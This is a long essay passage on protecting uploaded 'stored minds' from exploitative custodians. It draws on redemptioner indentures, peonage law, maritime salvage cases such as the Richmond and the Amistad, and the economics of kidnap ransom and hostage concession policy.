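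An indenture fixed the years of service, and employers bid money for them. If a servant had signed for eight years, competing employers would bid up to £20, and the captain would keep whatever was left after the cost of the voyage. Competition in Philadelphia didn't help the servant, who could benefit only if recruiters had competed in Europe before the signing. They apparently did, since Grubb (1985) found that this competition had eliminated most of the profit recruiters could expect from picking more valuable servants.

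### One custodian and no other bidders

A ship's captain was also the sole custodian of his passengers. They had protection because he could claim only a debt from them and because many people wanted to hire them. The same arrangement could protect a stored mind even if it existed on only one disk.

Suppose the salvage dealer may charge only what restoration costs him, which equals 2 years of the mind's labor. If employers compete by offering shorter terms, the mind ends up serving about 2 years. If the dealer may charge whatever he likes, employers will instead compete by offering him more money, each paying for the longest term the mind would accept. That could be 99 of its 100 years, and the dealer will keep the difference between the price and his cost. More bidders would then increase his profit without helping the mind.

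Capping the debt is also not enough when nobody else is bidding for the mind's labor, because the dealer can hire the mind himself and decide how much each year of work reduces the debt. If he credits it with a fiftieth of a fair wage, a debt of 2 years' labor takes 100 years to repay. In Philadelphia, free laborers' wages gave both sides an idea of what a servant's work was worth. A mind with unusual skills, or one whose custodian hides it from employers, may have no such wage to compare against.

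The redemptioners whose position was closest to a stored mind's were the sick, whom nobody wanted to buy. With no buyers competing for them, they depended on rules about how long the captain could hold them and who paid for their keep. Redemptioners also belonged to nobody when the sale began and, in Grubb's description, assigned themselves to the master they had chosen, which a stored mind cannot do while it is switched off.

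### Limiting the captain's claim

Pennsylvania's act of 1750 required a minimum space for each passenger and adequate provisions, but it left captains free to sell passengers' labor.

Stronger rules followed the arrival of a ship full of sick and starving people in November 1764. The next month, 65 men founded the German Society of Pennsylvania, with Keppele as president, and he got a bill through the colonial Assembly. Some merchants objected that redemptioners were free people making contracts in German, so nobody was exploiting them. That would answer a complaint that passengers could not read their contracts, but even passengers who understood every word had to sign to get off the ship.

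The act became law in May 1765. According to Zonderman, it barred captains from keeping passengers, even those in debt, aboard for more than 30 days after arrival unless they were sick or heavily pregnant. Large parties of passengers had to have a surgeon. Inspectors had to bring a German interpreter and ask the passengers how the captain had treated them. Only close relatives could owe a dead passenger's fare, and the act exempted widows and mothers. The act still allowed the sale of passengers' labor for as many years as they would agree to, and a widower could still owe his wife's fare.

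The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *An Act for establishing an Health-office*, whose passenger rules took effect in 1795, went further. Captains could no longer charge any surviving relative for passengers who had died. They had to feed waiting passengers for 30 days at the shipowner's expense, after which the cost went on the passenger's bill. If they let a passenger run up more than four dollars of credit for goods sold at sea, they could not recover the debt. This limit mattered because passengers at sea could buy only from the captain.

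The same act voided any promise a passenger made, aboard ship or after landing, to pay for somebody else's passage, unless the passenger had already paid for their own and then wanted to share the other person's debt. By that point the captain no longer had power over the passenger making the promise. A similar rule for stored minds would disregard any promise a mind made during a trial run, but would let it make the same promise later, when its custodian could no longer switch it off.

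The act was hard to enforce. Passengers had two months from the ship's arrival to bring a case, and by then many would have been working on farms far from the city. A passenger who lost owed the captain triple costs. Pennsylvania also had no authority in European ports. The captain of the *Hope* answered complaints by declaring himself the subject of a foreign power, and he tried to charge each redemptioner who found a buyer another $10 for expenses in quarantine. He refunded the money only after the German Society sued.

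In February 1818 Maryland passed *An act relative to German and Swiss Redemptioners*, whose preamble cites cruel treatment by both captains and masters. The state appointed a German-speaking register in each port, and Dorsey, in *The general public statutory law and public local law*, records that no indenture was valid unless the register drew it up or approved it. The text in the Maryland State Archives' *Session Laws, 1817* limits adults to four years' service. It also let a judge order a passenger ashore at the owners' expense if the captain mistreated the passenger or kept them aboard beyond 30 days. If no employer came forward within another 30 days, the captain lost any hold on the passenger and could pursue the fare only as an ordinary debt.

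Maryland's rule is the best precedent for a mind with one custodian and no bidders, but it would also have to require the custodian to restore the mind before suing for the cost, or to give a working copy to someone else who would restore it. A passenger who left the ship could live without the captain's help, but a stored mind gains nothing when its custodian's claim lapses unless someone runs it.

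The US Passenger Act of 1819 again addressed crowding, limiting ships to two passengers for every five tons and fining captains who carried more. It did not forbid paying for the voyage in labor, but the redemptioner trade died out soon afterwards. *Fleeing Europe, Finding Philadelphia* (Boyd, 2019) attributes its end to new laws on both sides of the Atlantic and a changed American economy. *The End of European Immigrant Servitude in the United-States* (Grubb, 1994) examined evidence for the last 60 years of the trade and rejected both legal restrictions and weak demand for servants as the cause. If Grubb is right, these laws did not end the trade, though they may have made it less cruel.

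### Who owes for the dead

Merchants who charged relatives for the dead could say that somebody had to bear the loss. But they already charged borrowers for that risk. A merchant named John Dick said in 1750 that it was customary to add about 15% to the fare of passengers who sailed on credit. Grubb's 1986 article gives a way to check whether this was excessive. If *d* is the share of borrowers who never repay, the merchant's return on each voyage is

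(1 − *d*) × (credit price ÷ cash price) − 1.

With a 15% markup and a normal return of about 1% on a loan lasting a few months, *d* comes to about 12%. So the markup was reasonable if roughly one borrower in eight died, fled or otherwise failed to pay. A merchant who charged everyone for this risk and then collected a dead man's fare from his widow was charging for the same risk twice, unless competition had already lowered the markup to account for such collections.

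A custodian that restores minds on credit may also lose some of them, and can reasonably spread the cost of those losses over the minds that wake up. If it does, it has no good claim to payment from the relatives of a mind that doesn't wake up.

Copying creates a problem that shipping merchants did not face. If a custodian runs three copies of a mind that owes ten years of labor, each copy remembers agreeing to serve. The custodian restored one person's record and advanced one sum, so the three should owe ten years between them. If each copy owed the full debt, the custodian could collect it as many times as it liked by making more copies.

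### Debt and the right to quit

None of the passenger laws let a servant leave a master before the term ended. Mittelberger reports that runaways served an extra week for each day of absence, a month for each week, and half a year for each month. American law later treated this kind of compulsion as the central wrong.

The Thirteenth Amendment (1865) abolished slavery and involuntary servitude, except as punishment for a crime. It left open whether servitude was involuntary if the worker had agreed to it in advance. Congress answered in the Peonage Act of 1867, which was aimed at debt labor in New Mexico but applied nationwide. The act forbade holding people to labor to pay a debt, whether or not they had agreed to it. People could still agree to work off what they owed, but the Supreme Court explained in *Clyatt v. United States* (1905) that they must be free to quit at any time, though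 the creditor could then sue them for breach of contract.

Alabama got around this by treating the unpaid debt as fraud. Lonzo Bailey took a $15 advance and agreed to a year of farm work at $12 a month, then left after a little over a month. Under state law, leaving without repaying was enough to presume that he had meant to cheat his employer from the start, and a rule of evidence stopped him from testifying about his intent. The court sentenced him to pay a $30 fine and costs or do 136 days of hard labor. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down the presumption because it let the state use criminal punishment to compel work for a debt. States could still punish fraud they proved. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, arguing that if breaking a contract was wrong, a state could add a criminal penalty without creating peonage.

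The majority had the stronger argument, for a reason the Court gave more clearly in *Pollock v. Williams* (1944). Workers' usual defense against harsh treatment is to change employers. An employer who can have them jailed for leaving has little reason to treat them decently, even if the original terms were fair. The right to quit protects people from what an employer does after they have signed, which they could not have bargained over.

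A restored mind would need more than this right. Bailey could leave the farm and take his body with him, but if a mind runs on its custodian's hardware, the custodian can accept its resignation and then switch it off. To be able to quit, the mind needs somewhere else to run, a way to move its current state there, and legal standing to insist on both.

The 1956 UN Supplementary Convention on the Abolition of Slavery defines debt bondage as the condition of someone who has pledged their own services, or those of a person under their control, as security for a debt. The arrangement counts as bondage if the fair value of the work does not go toward paying off the debt, or if the length and nature of the work are not limited and defined. A loan repaid through fairly valued work for a definite time falls outside the definition. Many of Grubb's redemptioners might therefore have fallen outside it,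 although the penalties for running away would have violated American peonage law.

The dealer who credits a mind with a fiftieth of its wage would violate the requirement to value the work fairly. The limit on length of service needs careful drafting for minds that run as software. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience four calendar years as 4,000 years. If the custodian rewinds the mind every evening to its first day of service, it will never remember serving more than a day and cannot know when its term is over, so someone other than the custodian would have to keep count.

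Debts for travel still bind workers, though the creditor is often a moneylender or recruiter at home. In a survey published in 2020, the Bangladesh Bureau of Statistics found that Bangladeshis who went abroad to work had paid an average of 17.6 months' earnings to get there. *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022), by the International Labour Organization, the rights group Walk Free and the International Organization for Migration, found that adult migrant workers were more than three times as likely as other adult workers to be in forced labor.

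The right to quit protects these workers less than it protected Bailey, because the lender still expects payment if they leave the job and may press their family for it. Under the ILO's principles on fair recruitment, which address this problem, workers should not pay recruitment fees, so the cost stays with employers. If a family borrows to pay a custodian's price, the restored mind could end up in the same position, free to leave the custodian but working for years to repay the lender.

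## Bargains struck during rescue at sea

A redemptioner agreed on the fare before leaving port, but the crew of a wrecked ship has to agree on a price with whoever turns up, and will promise almost anything. Admiralty courts, which hear disputes about ships, have long dealt with such promises under the law of salvage, which rewards someone who saves a ship or its cargo from danger without already being bound by contract to do so. The courts enforce reasonable bargains, and when they set aside an unreasonable one, they set the reward themselves. This offers a solution to the problem of the salvage dealer, who has no reason to restore a mind if the law lets him recover only his costs.

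### The auction of the *Richmond*'s cargo

The whaler *Richmond* left Long Island in July 1846. Three years later, with a nearly full cargo of oil and whalebone, it ran onto rocks in fog near the Bering Strait. The crew got ashore, but ice would close the sea within about three weeks, and the nearest safe port was in Hawaii, 5,000 miles away. The US Supreme Court recounted in *Post v. Jones*, heard in its December 1856 term, that the crew's only hope was the other whaling ships in the area.

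The *Elizabeth Frith* appeared on August 5, 1849, three days after the wreck. Its captain, Jonas Winters, was the brother of the *Richmond*'s captain, Philander Winters. Philander asked Jonas to take the crew aboard, help himself to the oil and leave as soon as possible. Two more whalers, the *Panama* and the *Junior*, arrived the next day. The *Junior*'s captain offered to take some of the crew and some of the oil, provided the oil was auctioned.

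At the auction, the *Frith*'s captain bid $1 a barrel for as much oil as he needed, and the other two bid 75 cents. The buyers had no reason to compete, because the wreck held more oil than all three ships could carry. The ship sold for $5. No money changed hands at the auction; the buyers were supposed to pay Philander Winters in Hawaii, but he died on the way there. According to the federal district court in *Jones et al. v. The Richmond*, the *Frith* took 600 barrels, or 18,860 gallons. That is about three cents a gallon. The *Frith* also took 6,000 pounds of whalebone, and its crew threw $800 worth of bread and barrel staves overboard to make room. Back home, the owners of the *Frith* and the *Panama* sold their entire cargoes, including what the two ships had caught themselves, for a little under $50,000.

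The *Richmond*'s owners sued. The district court upheld the sale because it found no fraud and no alternative except losing everything. It also thought the other ships' captains would never have carried someone else's oil home just to sue for a reward, since they could have caught enough whales to fill their holds in three or four days. A circuit court reversed the decision, and the Supreme Court agreed that the sale was void.

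Justice Robert Grier, writing for the Supreme Court, accepted that a captain may sell cargo in an emergency, but only where there is a market for it. In the sale of the *Richmond*'s cargo, he wrote, "one party had absolute power, and the other no choice but submission". The buyers argued that the sale had left the ship's owners better off than a total loss would have. Grier replied that this reasoning would justify every sale to a rescuer. It would also justify the dealer who demands 99 of a mind's 100 years.

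Grier did not need to find bad faith. He declined to decide whether Philander Winters was too ill to act or was under his brother's influence, and he accepted that the buyers had defended the case in good faith. A court that followed this approach could set aside a custodian's bargain without finding malice, as long as it found that the mind could not refuse and that the custodian had used this to set the price.

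Philander Winters was also bargaining with other people's property. He offered the owners' oil to the people who could get him home alive. A relative who bargains for a stored mind may be similarly tempted to offer what belongs to someone else.

The Supreme Court still gave the rescuers half the property's value at the first safe port, plus freight for carrying the owners' half on to New York, more than 20,000 miles further. The transfer had taken only a couple of days and involved little danger, but Grier thought the distance justified a generous award. He doubted that the rescuers' ships would have filled up on their own, because the whales were retreating toward the pole. He also rejected a customary rule that rescuers of abandoned property should get between a third and a half of it, preferring to fit the reward to the circumstances. *The Richmond* (1857) records that when the case returned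 to the circuit court, the judges made the rescuers pay the owners interest from the day the rescuers had sold the cargo.

### The modern rules

The *1989 International Convention on Salvage*, as published by the Centre for International Law, now governs many such disputes. Under Article 7, a court can annul or modify a contract if someone agreed to it under undue influence or the influence of danger and its terms are inequitable. A fair bargain made on a sinking ship therefore stands. A court can also annul or modify a contract if the payment is far too large or too small for the services rendered. This second ground applies even without pressure, and it also protects a rescuer who agreed to too little.

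If the parties have not validly agreed on a price, Article 13 lists ten criteria for setting the reward, including the value of what the rescuer saved, the danger, the rescuer's skill, expenses and risks, and how promptly the rescuer acted. The reward must be large enough to encourage rescues but cannot exceed the value of the property saved. A rescuer who saves nothing usually gets nothing, a rule known as "no cure, no pay".

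The Convention treats people differently from property. Article 10 requires every captain to help anyone in danger of being lost at sea, unless doing so would seriously endanger the captain's ship or the people on it. Under Article 16, people whose lives are saved owe no payment, though the article does not change national law on the subject. Someone who rescues people while others save the ship or cargo is entitled to a fair share of the others' reward.

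A captain who tells a drowning sailor "I'll pull you out for $10,000" is making a threat by the baseline test, because the captain already owes the rescue. At sea, a stranger who could save someone with moderate sacrifice has a settled duty to do so, but whether strangers have the same duty to stored minds remains an open question.

Rescuers may still receive money for saving lives if someone other than the people rescued pays it. In 1876 the English Court of Appeal set aside as inequitable an agreement to pay £4,000 for taking 550 pilgrims off a rock in the Red Sea, where they barely had room to stand. The court upheld an award of £1,800 instead, which the owners of the wrecked ship had to pay.

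### How large the reward should be

In *Salvors, Finders, Good Samaritans, and Other Rescuers* (1978), the economist William Landes and the legal scholar Richard Posner explained these awards as the court's substitute for the price that competing rescuers would have reached. An award must be high enough to attract rescuers, but not so high that they profit from the other side's desperation.

A tug that spends $100,000 on each rescue attempt and succeeds half the time needs $200,000 per success to break even if it earns nothing from failures. A reward of $250,000 for saving a $2 million ship leaves the tug $25,000 ahead per attempt on average, and the ship's owner keeps $1.75 million. If courts awarded only $150,000, the tug would lose $25,000 per attempt on average and would stay in port.

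An excessive reward also wastes resources. If the successful tug could claim the full $2 million, as many as ten tugs might race to the wreck before the chance of winning became too small to justify the cost. Ten tugs would together spend $1 million on a job that one could have done for $100,000, and the extra $900,000 would be wasted unless the additional tugs made success more likely. High prices for restoring minds could similarly encourage people to hunt for abandoned disks. Worse, a custodian would profit most if no one else could restore the mind, so it would have a reason to destroy other copies.

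### A reward for restoring a mind

A tribunal could award the dealer his costs, which equal 2 years of the mind's labor, and something extra. It could not simply copy the award in the *Richmond* case, because half of what the dealer saved would be 50 of the mind's 100 years, almost exactly what he would get by splitting the gains evenly. The limit in Article 13 would not help either, because the value saved is the mind's entire life.

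Article 14, which covers ships that threaten the environment, provides a better model. According to the International Maritime Organization's *International Convention on Salvage*, under the previous treaty, from 1910, a rescuer who towed a damaged tanker away from a sensitive coast but then lost the ship and its cargo got nothing, so few rescuers had reason to try. Article 14 lets such a rescuer recover expenses, including a fair rate for equipment and staff. A rescuer who prevents or limits the damage can get up to 30% more, and a tribunal can raise this to 100% if it thinks that fair. Under this rule, the dealer would get between 2 and 2.6 years' worth of labor, or 4 at most, however desperate the mind was. Covering the costs of honest failures would also encourage custodians to attempt difficult restorations.

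Several of the Convention's other rules would carry over well:

- Under Article 17, rescuers earn nothing for work they had already promised to do before the danger arose. A storage firm that took a fee to restore someone could not claim a further reward for doing it.
- Under Article 18, they can lose some or all of their pay if their own fault made the rescue necessary or harder, or if they behaved dishonestly. This should apply to a custodian who switched the mind off without its consent or edited it to obtain an agreement.
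- Under Article 8, they must let other rescuers help when the owner reasonably asks. The dealer could not stop a charity from copying the disk, though he could claim for what he had already spent.
- Under Article 19, they earn nothing if they ignore the owner's express and reasonable refusal of help. Somebody who left instructions not to be restored could prevent a custodian from charging for it.

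A limit based on costs also works only if those costs are genuine. The dealer might have to rent hardware from the only company that can still run an old file, which could name its own price. Marten notes in *Third-Party Agreements in the Salvage Context* that Article 7 clearly covers contracts between rescuers and the owners of endangered property, but that it is arguable whether it covers rescuers' contracts with third parties. Rules for restoration should cover both kinds of contract, because otherwise the hardware company could charge prices forbidden to the dealer.

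### Centuries in storage

Fair terms are in one respect easier to arrange for a stored mind than for a ship in distress. A captain has to agree on the spot, because a wreck can break up within days, and let a court correct the terms afterwards. A carefully kept record might last for centuries, so its custodian usually has time to ask a tribunal for terms before running the mind. Nobody then has to propose terms to a mind that the custodian can switch off again.

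The bill for storage is harder to deal with. If keeping the record costs a hundredth of a year's labor annually, 300 years of storage add 3 years of labor to what the dealer can claim. Compound interest at 3% raises that to nearly 2,400 years, many times the length of the life he is restoring. He could also increase the bill by delaying the restoration. A tribunal should therefore disallow compound interest and stop counting storage costs from the date when the dealer could reasonably have restored the mind. But a dealer who expects to lose money on storage may throw the disk away, so it would be safer to pay for storage each year from money set aside at the start.

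Rescuers at sea normally have two years from the end of a rescue to start a claim for payment. A similar deadline would stop a custodian from waking a mind and then holding an unspecified debt over it for the rest of its life.

### Who pays

The *Richmond*'s oil was valuable enough to reward its rescuers, who had also brought the crew home. A stored mind may have no property to pay with, especially if its estate ran out a century ago. Under the rule that rescued people owe nothing, the dealer would then go unpaid unless somebody else covered the cost, and he might leave the disk on the shelf.

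Picking people up at sea often takes little more than a detour, and the captain may need the same help some day. Restoring a mind is far more expensive, and the dealer may never need restoring himself. Landes and Posner also considered altruism, which leads some people to rescue others without expecting payment, but relying on it for something so expensive seems unwise.

The storage firm or its insurer should be the first to pay for restoration, much as the shipowner paid for the pilgrims, because the firm took money to keep the person safe. A public fund could cover minds whose firms have disappeared. If neither exists, letting the mind owe 2.6 years' worth of labor seems better than leaving it in storage, provided it is an ordinary debt and the mind stays free to choose and leave its employer. Such a debt departs from the rule for people rescued at sea and would be hard to defend if a fund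 could pay instead.

### A court, and a person to appear in it

There was no court near the Bering Strait. The *Richmond*'s owners got their money because the rescuing whalers brought the oil home to sell, which put their ships' owners and the proceeds within reach of a judge in New York. A custodian who sells a mind's labor may also need customers in a country with courts. One who wants loyalty, or labor for private use, doesn't need customers and so never has to come within a court's reach by selling anything.

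The courts also took about eight years to resolve the *Richmond* case. Interest could compensate the owners for the delay, but no court could give a mind back eight years it had spent in service. A tribunal would therefore need the power to suspend the bargain while it heard the case.

Even if a court is available, it might treat the mind as cargo. In August 1839 Lieutenant Thomas Gedney of the US Navy seized the schooner *Amistad* off Long Island. Africans whom slave traders had taken illegally to Cuba controlled the ship. They had killed the captain and cook and were trying to get home. Ragsdale (2002), in *Amistad*, recounts that Gedney and his crew claimed salvage and listed the Africans among the recovered cargo, as slaves worth an estimated $25,000.

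In *Gedney et al. v. L'Amistad* (1840), Judge Andrew Judson awarded the crew a third of the value of the ship and its goods but refused them salvage on the Africans. He reasoned that no law allowed him to sell the Africans and that their value in Connecticut was "not one cent", and did not rely on any rule that rescued people owe nothing. He separately found that they were free under Spanish law, and the Supreme Court ordered their release in 1841. But Judson ordered that Antonio, the dead captain's slave, be returned to the captain's heirs, because Spanish law recognized Antonio as property.

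Judson's reason for refusing salvage would not protect a stored mind in a country where stored minds could lawfully be sold. If its courts applied ordinary salvage law, they could award the rescuer a share of the mind's market value. The Convention also lets a rescuer keep saved property at the first port it reaches until the owner provides security for payment, so the custodian could keep the mind while its family looked for the money. A legislature would need to recognize stored minds as persons before extending salvage law to them.

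## Hostages and ransom

A mind that is switched off can't promise its custodian anything, but the custodian can demand immediate payment from its relatives, as a kidnapper would. The definition of hostage-taking in Article 1 of the *1979 International Convention Against the Taking of Hostages* (Centre for International Law, 1979) fits this conduct. It covers anyone who seizes or detains a person and threatens to kill, injure or continue to detain them in order to compel a third party to act or refrain from acting. The third party may be a state, an international organization, a company, a group or an individual, and the condition for release can be implicit.

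"Pay, or your mother stays on the disk" is a threat to continue a detention, so it seems to meet the definition even without a threat of violence. The custodian might instead offer a company its chief engineer in return for a contract, or demand that a government free prisoners. The article covers detaining as well as seizing, so a storage firm that accepted the mother with her consent could arguably commit the offense later by refusing to return her. A demand that the mother herself work for her release falls outside the article, because it compels no third party. A demand over a record that the law regards as property also falls outside it, though the custodian might still be guilty of theft or extortion.

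The United Nations' *International Convention Against the Taking of Hostages* (1979) has 176 parties, which must prosecute or extradite any suspect they find, wherever the offense took place. But the treaty does not apply if the offense took place in one country, the hostage and the suspect are both citizens of that country, and the suspect is still there. A family in dispute with a local storage firm would therefore have to rely on national law. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, also report that UN conventions against terrorism have had no effect, because each government waits for the others to enforce them.

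### Why families pay

Killing a hostage earns a kidnapper nothing, so a family has reason to doubt the threat. The economist Reinhard Selten modelled this problem in the 1970s, and *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) restates and extends his work. The kidnapper demands a sum *D*, and the family offers some amount *C*, up to *D*. The kidnapper then either frees the hostage for *C* or kills the hostage, and the police may or may not catch him. Killing forgoes the ransom and carries at least as heavy a punishment, so a purely rational kidnapper would always free the hostage, even for nothing.

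Selten therefore assumed that a disappointed kidnapper might act irrationally and kill the hostage anyway, with probability

*a*(1 − *C*/*D*),

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1. If the family offers nothing, this probability is *a*. If it pays in full, the probability is zero.

Suppose the hostage's death would be as bad for the family as losing *W* dollars, and the police have a chance *q* of catching the kidnapper and recovering the ransom. The kidnapper's best demand, which is also the largest one the family will meet in full, is

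*D* = *a*/(1 + *a*) × *W*/(1 − *q*).

If *W* is $1 million, *a* is 25% and *q* is 20%, this comes to $250,000. Asking for more gets the kidnapper less, because each dollar the family offers then does less to reduce the risk of death. At a demand of $400,000 the family's best offer falls to $25,000, and above about $417,000 it offers nothing. If *a* were zero, the kidnapper could get nothing, so he benefits from seeming a little unstable.

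If better policing raises *q* to 50%, the best demand in this model rises to $400,000, because the family expects to get its money back half the time. The kidnapper still keeps $200,000 on average, but his chance of punishment rises from one in five to one in two, so fewer people would attempt a kidnapping.

In Iqbal and colleagues' model, the chance of capture depends on what the kidnapper does with the hostage. If freeing a hostage makes capture more likely than killing one, perhaps because freed hostages talk to the police, then killing may become the rational choice. A custodian of a stored mind has less to fear from a witness, because a mind that stayed off in custody saw nothing, and a custodian who did run it can return a state saved beforehand.

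### Getting the hostage back

In Selten's model, payment and release are a single exchange. In practice the family may have to pay first, and a kidnapper who already has the money can keep the hostage and ask for more. If the family sees only an even chance of release after paying, it should pay at most half of what a guaranteed release would be worth. Both kidnappers and families would therefore gain if families could trust a promise to release the hostage after payment.

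A gang that kidnaps regularly could earn a reputation for keeping its word, but a foreign family has no easy way to learn whether it did so before and will probably never deal with it again. Anja Shortland, a political economist at King's College London, argues that insurers solve both problems. In a post for the economists' society SIOE, she writes that around 20 underwriters at Lloyd's of London dominate the world market for kidnap insurance and share information with one another. A gang that kills a hostage after payment therefore risks its future dealings with every insured employer.

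Shortland (2019), in *Held to ransom*, asks how employers can look after kidnapped staff without encouraging every criminal or rebel group in the region to target them repeatedly. Part of the answer is to keep ransoms low. According to her paper *Governing Kidnap for Ransom*, unusually large profits set off kidnapping booms, which undermine the insurance market. But any one insurer could please its own client by paying quickly and leave its competitors to face higher demands, so insurers have to cooperate.

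Anja Shortland's book *Kidnap* (2019) describes negotiators who raise their offers by smaller and smaller amounts. If an offer starts at $50,000 and rises by $25,000, then by $12,500, with each raise half the one before, it never reaches $100,000, and the kidnapper can see that the money is running out.

Governments tend to bargain worse than insurers. Shortland points out in *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* that government negotiators have no obvious budget and often care more about settling quickly than about the price. Governments pay millions, and the payments reliably lead to new kidnappings.

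If a storage firm wanted more customers, insurers could probably discipline it by refusing to cover anyone who stored a mind with a firm that had broken its word. But a thief who has one valuable record and doesn't plan to steal another has no reputation to protect. Insurers have also had less success controlling ransomware payments, according to King's College London's *From Somali pirates to ransomware*.

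### When refusing to pay works

Kidnapping for ransom would presumably stop if nobody paid. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) asked when a government would want to commit in advance to refuse hostage-takers' demands. As Sandler and Arce explain their game, the government first decides how much to spend on making hostage-taking difficult. The terrorists then attack if they expect to gain, given their chances of capturing someone and of winning concessions.

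In a simplified version, a kidnapper gains 100 if someone pays and loses 20 if nobody does. If he expects payment with probability *p*, kidnapping is worthwhile when 100*p* is greater than 20(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above one in six. A family's private resolve never to pay does not protect it, because the kidnapper acts on what he expects families to do.

Announcing a resolution to refuse ransom may not help a family much either, because they will want to abandon it once someone is missing. Governments have the same difficulty, since they don't know in advance what they will lose by refusing and will regret the pledge if the hostages are valuable enough. The United States and Israel both had policies of refusing, but the Reagan administration sold arms to Iran in the mid-1980s to free Americans held in Lebanon, and Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren whom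 terrorists captured at Maalot in 1974.

Refusing to pay also fails to deter kidnappers who benefit without payment, for instance from publicity. If an unpaid kidnapping gains them 5 instead of costing them 20, they will go ahead even if they are certain nobody will pay.

A custodian who already has the mind, and pays almost nothing to store it, might lose only 1 if the family refuses to pay a ransom and gain 100 if it pays. Demanding a ransom is then worthwhile if the chance of payment is above 1 in 101, so a custodian might try even if 98 families in 100 refused.

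Someone going into storage could try to convince the custodian that no ransom will be paid by putting their money in a trust that forbids ransom payments and making this public. The custodian might then approach the person's children, who have their own money. Similarly, Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, recounts that Argentina's government refused to make concessions in the 1970s, so guerrillas turned to corporations, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

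### Countries that pay and countries that refuse

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, estimated how much concessions encourage later kidnappings. They studied the United States and Britain, which say they refuse to make concessions; the rest of the European Union; and ten countries with a record of conceding, including France, Germany and Italy. They used a statistical model to identify when the rate of kidnappings changed. Between 2001 and 2013, terrorists' successes in winning concessions led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. Between 1978 and 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%. In Horner's *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), Sandler says a government that buys back one hostage can expect terrorists to take about one more.

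These estimates depend on knowing who conceded. Jenkins reports that the researchers counted concessions in 10.7% of American cases between 2001 and 2013, and in 23.8% of cases involving the ten conceding countries. The gap is smaller than the countries' reputations suggest, perhaps because governments hide what they pay. Jenkins also notes that some of the kidnappers operated in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier targets than Americans or Britons.

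New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates captured between 2001 and 2016. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, but only 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans. Captors murdered 90 of the 1,185, including 41 Americans.

Refusing to pay ransom did not seem to protect a country's citizens from capture. The hostages included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. France often paid and Britain did not, but kidnappers took their citizens at nearly the same rate, about 2.2 per million of population. A better comparison would use the number of citizens living or working in dangerous places instead of total population, but that number is much harder to find.

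Both studies can be right, because they mostly measure different things. Brandt and colleagues estimate how many more people kidnappers take after earlier successes, while New America's clearest results are about what happens to captives. Kidnappers may also seize whatever foreigners they can find, as Loertscher and Milton concluded in a 2015 West Point study that Jenkins discusses. In that case, French payments would put British travelers at risk too, and comparing the two countries would not reveal that added risk.

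A rough calculation combines the two sets of figures. If jihadists took 10 citizens of a country that refuses to pay, and freed a third of them, as they did with British captives, about 7 would not come home. If paying increased kidnappings by 87%, they would take about 19, and at the EU's release rate about 4 would not come home. Paying would then nearly double the number of captives but roughly halve the number who do not come home.

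This is not enough to justify paying. It leaves out what the kidnappers do with the money, and the citizens of other countries they kidnap because it is profitable. Jihadists also had other reasons to kill Americans and Britons, whose governments were at war with them.

Jenkins thinks catching kidnappers matters more than either policy. American families have always been free to pay a domestic ransom. But after the kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's baby, the federal government took a much larger role, the FBI eventually caught nearly all kidnappers, and the crime became rare. Italy, which had 487 criminal kidnappings between 1970 and 1982, banned payments and froze some bank accounts, with little apparent effect.

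The simplified game supports Jenkins on this point. Suppose the custodian loses 1 if a ransom demand is refused, and also faces an expected penalty of 30 for making the demand, whether or not anyone pays. Demanding a ransom is then worthwhile only if the chance of payment is above 31%.

### Detention by governments

Police cannot arrest a foreign government that jails a tourist on a pretext and waits for offers, so other governments have tried to deter the practice with penalties. In September 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that allows the secretary of state to designate a country a state sponsor of wrongful detention. The United States can then impose measures such as sanctions, export controls and travel restrictions. Like the penalty of 30, these measures could hurt the detaining country whether or not anyone paid.

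In May 2025 France sued Iran at the International Court of Justice for denying proper consular access to Cécile Kohler and Jacques Paris, two French citizens whom France called state hostages. France withdrew the case in September, and in November Iran let the pair move from prison to the French embassy in Tehran. If the withdrawal helped to get them out of prison, the lawsuit had given France another concession to offer Iran.

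A country with a data center full of foreigners' stored minds could put the same pressure on other governments without arresting anyone. It could cite an export rule or a criminal investigation as its reason for keeping them, and never say what it wanted in return.

### A hostage who can wait

A mind that is switched off does not suffer, age or miss anyone. This weakens the threat to keep it, because a family that refuses to pay may only be postponing a reunion. If relatives think they have an even chance of recovering the mind later, perhaps through a police raid, their expected loss halves. By Selten's formula, so does the ransom, from $250,000 to $125,000.

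Waiting is harder on the relatives than on the custodian. A husband of 75 cannot bargain for 20 years. The custodian can, because it only has to store a disk, whereas an ordinary kidnapper has to feed, guard and hide a prisoner. After the husband dies, the custodian can ask the children for the ransom, and later the grandchildren. If the chance that somebody pays is 3% a year, it reaches 78% over 50 years.

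Deletion is a weak threat when the custodian has a single copy, since it would destroy the only thing the family wants to buy. The family would have to think him unstable to believe him. If he has several copies, he can delete or torment one and still have others to ransom, so the threat is credible even if he is rational. Jenkins notes that kidnappers with many captives may kill some to hurry payment for the rest. A custodian could do this with copies of one woman and send her family the recordings. A stored copy doesn't suffer while it is off, but the custodian can choose to run it, and at a thousand times human speed it could experience more than five years of mistreatment in a weekend.

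Copying also makes the promise of release less reliable. The custodian can prove that he has the mother by waking a copy to answer a question only she could answer, but this doesn't prove that the record he hands over will be complete or unedited, or that he won't keep another. During the American arms sales to Iran, the kidnappers in Lebanon freed some hostages and took others, which gave them what Jenkins calls a "bank account" of hostages. A custodian with a spare copy would still have a hostage without kidnapping anyone else. Insurers could punish him for breaking his promise only if they found out, and a promise to delete a file is as hard to check here as with ransomware.

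If the family had their own backup of the mother from last month, the custodian could sell them only the missing month. But the backup would not protect the copy he still holds. If he can no longer sell her return, he may threaten to hurt that copy instead.

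## Ransomware and stolen data

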